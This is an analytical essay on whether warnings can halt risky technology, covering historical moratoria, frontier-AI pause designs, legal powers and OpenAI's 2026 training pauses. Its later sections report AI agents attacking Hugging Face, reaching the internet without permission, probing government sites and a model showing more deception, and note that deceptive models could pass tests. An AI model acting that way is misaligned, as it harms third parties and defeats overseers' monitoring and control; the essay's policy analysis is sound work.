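Preparation can help governments act quickly after a nuclear accident. Within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions, one on giving notice of accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and treaty drafters, and the Soviet Union was already a member. But preparation didn't guarantee a binding agreement. The Fukushima accident of 2011 led only to a non-binding action plan, although it had the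 same top severity rating and the same agency was involved. The Chernobyl conventions also didn't stop anyone from running a reactor.

The protection of the ozone layer is a more popular precedent. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone and discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985. By 1987, governments had agreed on a treaty against the chemicals. But DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had by then developed profitable substitutes. Governments were choosing a fix that industry could accept, so the treaty is weak evidence about whether people would stop without one.

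Prepared people can also respond to the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the September 2001 attacks, organised by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They think politicians might use a minor AI accident in the same way to ban superintelligence research. That would suit advocates of a halt, but officials who have long wanted a national AI project or a military programme could use an accident just as easily.

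### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful test because officials had detailed evidence, clear legal powers and a fix on the way. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A fault in that one sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quickly issued an emergency directive reminding crews how to respond, and Boeing began a redesign, but 737 MAXs kept flying in the meantime.

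In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a repair, the 737 MAX fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, during its life of about 30 years, even with the emergency directive in force (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). They expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. In November, a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that the work might take about six weeks.

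A rough calculation may help explain why officials felt able to wait. Fifteen crashes over 30 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 350 aircraft flying from December to July add up to about 200 aircraft-years, which implies a 2% chance of another crash before the fix arrived. But the analysts had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when the software misfired. If half of pilots did, the same calculation gives about one crash before July. There was already reason to doubt the assumption, because in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

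The estimate may never have reached the people with the most power to act on it. FAA staff presented it to a review board in Seattle, but the committee could not establish which senior leaders knew of it. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, told investigators he wasn't familiar with the details. He confirmed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait, and said the design relied on pilots as part of the system. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

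On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in circumstances very similar to the first crash, killing all 157 people on board. Within two days China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the model. The FAA's acting head said on the evening of 12 March that he saw no basis for doing so, then grounded it the next day. The first crash had provided 132 days of warning before the second, and the FAA took 135 days to halt flights.

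The fix took much longer than anyone had promised. By September 2020, the FAA had only tentatively approved the design changes (Fortune, 2020), and it did not let the aircraft return to service until that November. Regulators therefore kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months without a finished fix, at great cost to Boeing. They could have grounded it after the first crash, but they held back partly because they believed a repair was close. This suggests that people can be less willing to stop when a fix seems close.

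That is worrying for AI, because a developer can nearly always offer a partial fix, such as another round of retraining, and say that a better one is coming. Boeing's engineers at least knew which piece of software was at fault, while AI developers may not know what in a model is causing the problem.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Molecular biologists once stopped much earlier, before anyone had been harmed. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer, though nobody knew whether this was possible. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk, and in July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds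 of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have inserted DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses.

The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions graded by risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed stronger physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and scientists still held off on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

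Biologists stopped without a fix and found an adequate one, containment, within eight months. Containment would limit any damage, so they didn't need to know whether the original fear was justified. The fear turned out to be largely unfounded, and regulators later relaxed the rules. AI developers can copy part of this approach by running a model in isolation, but a capable model can look for ways out.

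The timing also helped, because Genentech, the first company built on the technique, didn't open until 1976, a year after Asilomar. The academics who agreed to wait risked losing a scientific race, but their rivals had agreed to wait too. If Genentech and a dozen competitors had already raised billions of dollars, the letter might have had a very different reception.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

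Forty years later the US government paused gain-of-function research on some viruses after a series of laboratory accidents. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and the agency disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu. Workers at the NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories were always safe.

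On 17 October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later allowed ten of them to resume. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system of expert review for such proposals. The danger still had no technical fix, but officials had decided that case-by-case judgement was good enough.

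This episode complicates Soares's argument. Minor accidents led the American government to stop some of this research within about four months, while a pandemic that killed millions had produced no comparable stop by the time he wrote. The amount of harm evidently matters less than one might expect. In 2014 the mistakes were undeniable, the government had made them, and it could respond by withholding its own money. After 2020 scientists and politicians disputed what had happened.

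But the pause also supports Soares's pessimism about coordination. It covered only American federal funds, so laboratories elsewhere could continue. It lasted three years and ended about two years before the pandemic. A similar halt would do little about frontier AI, which companies in more than one country develop with private money.

### Mirror life, 2024–26

The most recent case is *mirror life*, which nobody has yet built. Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and natural organisms almost always use the same one. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not keep them in check. They urged that nobody create such organisms unless compelling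 evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They made no exception for bacteria with built-in safeguards.

The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) estimates that the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away. Most existing antibiotics would not work against mirror bacteria. Scientists might develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. The warning therefore came early but without an adequate fix, which is close to the situation that advocates of an AI halt describe.

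The response so far has been encouraging. The EU, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism. Contributors to Think Global Health wrote that, as far as they know, all research with that goal has stopped. Kate Adamala, one of the 38 scientists, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described mirror organisms as still hypothetical and reported a possible method of detecting them.

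There is less agreement about the research that leads up to mirror life. Chemists are making longer mirror-image DNA and larger mirror-image proteins, which might become useful medicines. WHO does not regard these molecules as a focus of concern. Some scientists want research to stop short of a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others call a broad moratorium on early research premature, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review article.

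No binding rule has followed either. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist quoted there, was disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium. For now the halt depends on the good sense of a small number of scientists. They have also given up little by stopping, because none of them could have made a mirror organism soon and chemists can produce the useful molecules without one. The halt will be harder to maintain if mirror life becomes cheap to make or someone finds a profitable use for it.

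### What separates the cases

| Case | Who had to stop | Who could make them | Money at stake | Harm before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | One manufacturer and 59 airlines | National aviation authorities | Billions of dollars | 346 deaths in the two crashes |
| Recombinant DNA | A small field of academic laboratories | Nobody worldwide | Little at the time | None known |
| Gain-of-function research | 21 US-funded projects | The US government, as funder | Research grants | Laboratory accidents, no illness |
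| Mirror life | A few research groups | Nobody worldwide | Little so far | None |

The clearest difference between the cases is how much money was at stake. Scientists stopped voluntarily, before anyone had been hurt, when they were giving up very little. The only halt that cost billions, Boeing's, came after two crashes, although regulators had the power to impose it after one. Frontier AI involves much more money than Boeing's halt did, and the feared catastrophe is as hypothetical as a plague of mirror bacteria. None of the four cases shows people giving up something so profitable before it had killed anyone.

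Legal power let officials order a halt quickly once they had decided on one, but it didn't make them decide. The FAA refused for months to ground the aircraft, then reversed its position in a day in March 2019. It acted last, when other countries had already grounded it and the FAA's refusal looked increasingly odd. A few regulators who act early may be able to get the others to follow, provided each has something of its own to stop. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so they have less to stop than China and Britain had in 2019 ("What has to be stopped, and who can stop it?").

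The comparison is more hopeful on the number of people who have to agree. Eleven scientists could speak for much of a new field in 1974, and today a handful of companies build the most capable models. The companies' leaders know one another and often describe the danger in similar terms. But the biologists could wait without fearing that a rival would put them out of business.

Even the successful halts took months. The White House took about four months to call a halt after the laboratory accidents of 2014. The biologists took 13 months from their first collective alarm to the letter that stopped the work. Amodei gave a warning time of 6 to 12 months for a destructive swarm of AI agents, which would be long enough for a halt at the White House's pace but not at the biologists'.

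### A wider check

Four chosen cases can't show how often warnings lead to halts. A moratorium has a name and a date, which makes it easier to find than a warning that everyone ignored, so any list of famous examples will probably contain too many successes. Manufacturers went on selling tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol for decades after doctors had good evidence of harm.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is a broader collection, but it doesn't give a rate either. By design it collects successes, cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or risks to others. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of which still need proper study. These collections are useful against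 the claim that people never turn down a powerful technology. To estimate how often they do, someone would also have to count the technologies that people pursued despite similar warnings.

The collection does include technologies with incentives comparable to AI's. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate to limit warming, would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No general law forbids it, yet opposition from scientists and activists has held back even research. However, the benefit would be spread over the whole world, and no company could have collected more than a fraction of it, whereas an AI developer expects to keep a good part of what it earns.

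Nuclear power is a closer match, since companies and governments had already invested heavily in it. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) lists it as one of three subjects Jeffrey Heninger has studied for the project, along with geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter and more expensive safety rules. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and American regulators approved no new ones until 2012. Japan went further after Fukushima and shut down all its reactors for a time (see "What does a halt cost?").

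Three Mile Island thus comes close to the example that the four cases lack, in which people held back a valuable industry after a near miss. It is an imperfect example because orders for new reactors had already been falling due to rising costs and weaker demand for electricity, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. Existing reactors kept running. Americans gave up expansion more readily than what they already had, and most proposals for an AI halt would roughly ask them to give up only expansion. But an AI company that stops building better models has no substitute for them, as utilities had in coal and gas.

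Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to prevent its spread. Countries that flout international rules seldom attract innovators, but once a technology exists, they can copy the design and see how useful it is. This favours halting early. A warning from a laboratory experiment or a forecast, like the one about mirror life, can come before the dangerous technology exists, while a warning from an accident usually comes after, when other people may have begun to copy it.

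## What has to be stopped, and who can stop it?

A halt to frontier AI is harder to define than the grounding of the 737 MAX, when it was clear which planes were covered and whether they were flying. An AI developer trains new models, uses finished ones for research and sells customers access to them at the same time, often on the same computers. An order that covers one of these activities may leave the others running.

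### Training runs

A training run is a program spread over thousands of chips, and its developer can stop it within minutes. Engineers save copies of the model at intervals in case the hardware fails, so the developer can try a stop and resume later with little lost work. But a saved copy is a working model, and if the run was nearly finished, it may be almost as capable as the model the halt was meant to prevent. A halt on training therefore has to cover the use of unfinished models too.

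Stopping the run also doesn't stop the research behind it. Developers test new methods on small models, and a better method makes the next large run more productive whenever it starts. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) allows that a company could stop only its frontier training runs or stop small-scale capability research as well. The stricter version takes longer because managers have to find other work for their researchers (Irving suggests alignment and products). A company that pauses alone can define the pause around its own teams and projects, which he thinks is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

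### Use of a finished model for AI research

A developer can withdraw its staff's access to a model in an afternoon, but deciding which uses to forbid is harder. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum of uses. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters training data. At the other, a future model might build its successor, which builds the next one, with no human taking part or understanding what is happening. Amodei thinks this could soon be possible and that no company should do it, but most of what companies do lies between these extremes.

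A ban on using new models for AI research would still let human researchers continue their work with help from older models. It would also be hard to enforce, because asking a model to fix training software looks much the same to an outsider as asking it to fix a billing system. Inspectors would need records of what each task was for.

### Public services

A developer can quickly withdraw a service that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available, and the order did not prevent American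 staff from using the two models or training their successors.

Anthropic had released the models only shortly before, so probably few customers had come to depend on them. A service that people have used for years is much harder to withdraw. Businesses build products around a particular model and adjust to its quirks, and some have no replacement ready. Withdrawing a model takes away something that works, and its users know what they have lost, whereas customers have never had the improvements in a model that is held back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. They protested even though no government was involved and a newer model was available.

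Suddenly withdrawing a model can also do harm, for example if a hospital or a power company relies on it. Developers could reduce this harm by keeping an older, safer model ready to take over. But a regulator with doubts about a system has good reason to act before release, when the system has the fewest defenders.

### Published and stolen weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer shut the model down. Hosting companies can delete the files, and cloud companies can refuse to run them, which would make a very large model difficult for most people to use. But anyone with a copy and enough hardware can keep running it. So can someone who steals the weights, and they are unlikely to disclose the theft.

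In practice, then, a halt has to come before publication and include protection against theft. In a post for the AI Futures Project, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) points out that thieves don't need the finished model, because they could steal the algorithms and train their own. A company that stopped just short of a dangerous model would still have most of the methods for building one on its computers. Westover acknowledges that this isn't a conclusive reason to stop today, because slightly better models might help companies secure their systems, and a pause at that point might work better.

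### Why a ban on releases isn't enough

A developer banned from releasing its models can still make them more capable in private. The ban might even speed up that work for a while.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, gives an invented but plausible breakdown of one company's computing power, with 64% going to research and development on capabilities and 19% to serving customers. If a ban on releasing new models drove all the customers away and the company gave their share to its researchers, capability research would get 30% more computing power. Most customers would probably keep using older models, and a company that lost its income would eventually have to cut back. Still, the ban could at first have the opposite of its intended effect, and outsiders would know less about what the newest models can do.

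### Three designs for a trigger

A halt also needs a rule for when it begins. One design puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, development stops until the developer answers their objections.

Westover argues that relying on auditors to identify dangerous deployments would stop companies too late, even if the auditors never missed one. It would be like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. A late stop would leave little time to negotiate with other countries, which would have no particular reason to believe a company's promise to stop in future. Companies would also have an incentive to avoid tests in which their models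 might behave badly.

Westover says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses 0.25% as a target for existential risk, and notes that an 80% chance of safety may be much easier to reach than real confidence. If auditors start with an 80% chance that a model is safe, they need evidence about 100 times more likely to appear if the model is safe than if it is not to cut the chance of danger from 20% to 0.25%. Good behaviour in tests is poor evidence, because a deceptive model would behave well in tests too.

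Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects this to give a stamp of approval to companies that continue dangerous development, and possibly to lead to favouritism towards some of them.

The best reply is that a regulator could meet the first set of objections by demanding a safety case before training or internal use, and by making protection against theft part of it. If the science needed for a convincing case is missing, an honest auditor will refuse every dangerous model, which is what advocates of a halt want. Westover is really predicting that auditors won't be strict enough. The history of the 737 MAX lends this some support, because the FAA relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots.

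The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a well-run system based on risk as ideal, because companies would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient, and could advance when they had a strong safety case. But the group objects that risk assessment is subjective, so the system would work badly under a malicious or incompetent government.

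Larsen and Dean propose capping the computing power a company spends on improving capabilities, which wouldn't require a verdict on whether a model is safe. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They estimate very roughly that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI self-improvement, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to arrange something more durable.

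A cap can start immediately, without proof of danger, but it has weaknesses. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capability work precisely, and they would count safety research as capability work if it also made models more capable. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs are fairly easy to game.

A cap set as a share of total computing power also weakens as the total grows. If the total triples every year, a company that cuts capability research from 64% to 15% will be back at its original amount after about 16 months. Westover mentions a version that avoids this by fixing the limit at zero or at 10% of what the company was spending at the end of 2026. Better algorithms would still let researchers do more within the 10% limit.

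In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulator who can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research, but may not delay any capability beyond a deadline. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers early on reduces that to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. This suggests that within a short permitted delay, doing more safety research matters more than slowing capabilities. But a regulator who had to accept a 51% chance of catastrophe might reasonably question the deadline.

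The waiting period, which keeps a new model out of AI research for a fixed time, is the simplest of the three designs. It doesn't require anyone to judge the model's safety, though someone must decide how large an improvement counts as a new model. The rule also does not restrict training, human research or older models. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that it needs almost the same records as a cap, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored computers.

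A fixed waiting period ends on schedule whether or not anyone has found a problem, so by itself it paces development but can't respond to a warning. It becomes a halt only if an official can extend it. Caps similarly slow a company down without settling when it may speed up again. Deciding that requires something like a safety case, even if the science is immature. Leicht, who opposes a pause but wants governments to be able to slow AI down, would combine limits on inputs, safety standards and speed limits in sequence. This seems sensible because a simple rule can take effect soon after a warning, and the months gained can be used to learn how to judge a safety case.

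### The Waymo freeway ban

California's decision to ban Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways shows what can prompt a regulator with real authority to act. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

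On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban applied to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, so the company could not avoid it by reclassifying its trips as experiments. Although the order covered only California, Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars kept running on city streets.

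The department acted six days after the construction incident, although nobody had been hurt. It didn't have to show that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers, and overall they probably aren't. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The department also didn't need to know how to repair the software. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, so the company has to find the fix while its cars stay off the freeways.

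But the response was slower than the six days suggest. The department complained of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had led to a pause in freeway rides earlier in the year. Officials had let the company try a fix first, much as the FAA did with Boeing.

By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops. Restricting a permit takes vehicles off the road, whereas a recall by itself only commits the manufacturer to repairing a defect.

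The department had several advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Waymo needs a permit to operate, but American developers can train a model without one. Anyone with a phone can film a car on a freeway, while few people can see what a company does with an unreleased model. The restriction was also narrow, and passengers could still reach their destinations on slower roads.

### Legal powers in December 2026

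No authority in Europe or the United States has comparable control over frontier AI.

| Authority | Stop training? | Stop internal use? | Stop a public service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No, before a model goes on the EU market | Very limited | Yes, within the EU |
| California and New York, under their frontier AI laws | No | No | No |
| US Commerce Department, under export law | No clear power | Only by foreign nationals | In practice yes, on a disputed legal basis |

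The European Commission has the clearest power. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can call on the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

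The EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Developers have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, so European officials may learn of a dangerous training run that they have no power to stop. An American company could also leave the European market and continue development at home.

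California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Both rely on fines, and neither lets an official block a model. A state attorney general could use general consumer law to ask a court to restrain a harmful product, but the two sides would have to argue over the evidence first.

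Congress has not given the federal government an explicit power to stop AI development either, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department improvised with an export-control order. Reuters reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use Anthropic's models. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. That helps explain how the department acted so fast.

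Its legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model isn't a release, because the customer gets answers without seeing the weights or the source code. The department had itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release.

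The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. But the rules on releases inside the country exclude finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code.

One company sued on 23 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reported that the department withdrew the controls a week later, 18 days after imposing them. The federal government can thus take a model offline in hours if the developer complies before contesting the order. Basing a halt of several years on the same power would be risky, because a court might strike it down and it wouldn't cover training by American staff in the United States.

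The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, gives no one new power to halt AI development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since told developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors might find a reason to halt, but a company that ignored them would break its promise without breaking the law.

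### Proposals for a power to halt

The law that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would apply earlier in development than the Accord or the EU Act, because it would let the government block training and internal deployment, as well as releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had received such a decision in June. Lifland doubts that any process can prevent disputes while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

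A qualified agency could also substantially lengthen Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. That power matters more than the initial length because it would let officials turn a routine delay into a halt after a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei would also leave states free to go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the federal law.

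Members of Congress have also proposed legislation along these lines. A bill proposed in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December there were three broader proposals to let the government block dangerous models. Among these, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, while the FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, would set no binding federal safety standards.

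Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the strongest measure. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. Officials could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing frontier models. These powers would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

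Any of these bills would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, describes the administration as committed to light regulation. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the first sign of a destructive swarm appeared on the day the Act became law, the 6 to 12 months of warning that Amodei estimates would run out at least six months before most of the Act was in force. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost from the start, but would have to decide when to do so without most of the testing system that the Act is supposed to create.

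## What did the AI pauses of 2026 achieve?

Two companies halted some of their own work while lawmakers argued over who should be able to order a halt. OpenAI stopped parts of its training in July 2026 and again in September, and shelved a model planned for release in October. Anthropic paused some training over the summer, then announced in November that it would start its next model late. Neither company had a fix for the behaviour that worried it, so the pauses are a small but real test of whether a warning can lead people to stop without a fix. OpenAI's stops came within days of a warning, and most of the work was running again within weeks.

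### OpenAI's first pause, July and August

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut the swarm down, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). The company then stopped work in stages, which it described a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It began with *inference* (running a model to get answers or actions), and stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

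In late July the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its post doesn't mention pausing pre-training.

A second warning came on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI gives both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. The dates suggest that the attack led to the two-week pause and the finding prolonged some of the restrictions.

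OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, Fortune (2026) reported. Before ending the pause, the company wanted to strengthen its research environments, attack them itself to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*) and extend its monitoring. For the largest run, it also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted that run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed it by some weeks.

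By then OpenAI did have evidence that Astra was better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had tested both on the hardest tasks from the exercise its agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face, with decoy targets added to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried.

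That is a large improvement on a relevant test, but the pause can't have contributed much to it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pre-training. The test also resembled an incident the company already knew about. The run OpenAI restarted was for future versions of Astra, whose behaviour might change with further training.

The improvement in monitoring is easier to trace to the pause. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and left some training and testing that involved tools unmonitored. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within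 another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Halting a single job could therefore take about an hour. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

OpenAI also began reviewing its agents' past activity, and Kahn reports that it has acknowledged dozens more incidents of unauthorised actions, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Some of these might have served as earlier warnings if the company had recognised them at the time. OpenAI responded quickly to the attack because it could stop its own work without anyone else's agreement, but it could not respond to incidents it had not noticed.

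### The second pause, September

The improvements of August lasted less than five weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet without permission and contacted a public chatbot. The incident was much less serious than an attack by hundreds of agents, but OpenAI responded more broadly. It stopped the run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-based inference for its most capable models, as Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported.

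KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the wider decision to Friday 25 September, five days after the incident. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use restarted on 1 October, so the wider pause lasted about six days.

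The incident is relevant to the argument about safety cases because OpenAI's safety case for this work relied on a false assumption, that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It had just spent weeks strengthening these defences and had good reason to check them. An outside auditor might have caught the mistake, or might have accepted the assumption as OpenAI did.

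When OpenAI restarted training, the models no longer had internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from OpenAI, attributes the restart to stronger containment. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI відновлює навчання ШІ, але без доступу до Інтернету*, the company considers offline training the responsible course given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

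That may have been reasonable, but containment still needed more work. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the second pause, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal's report described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

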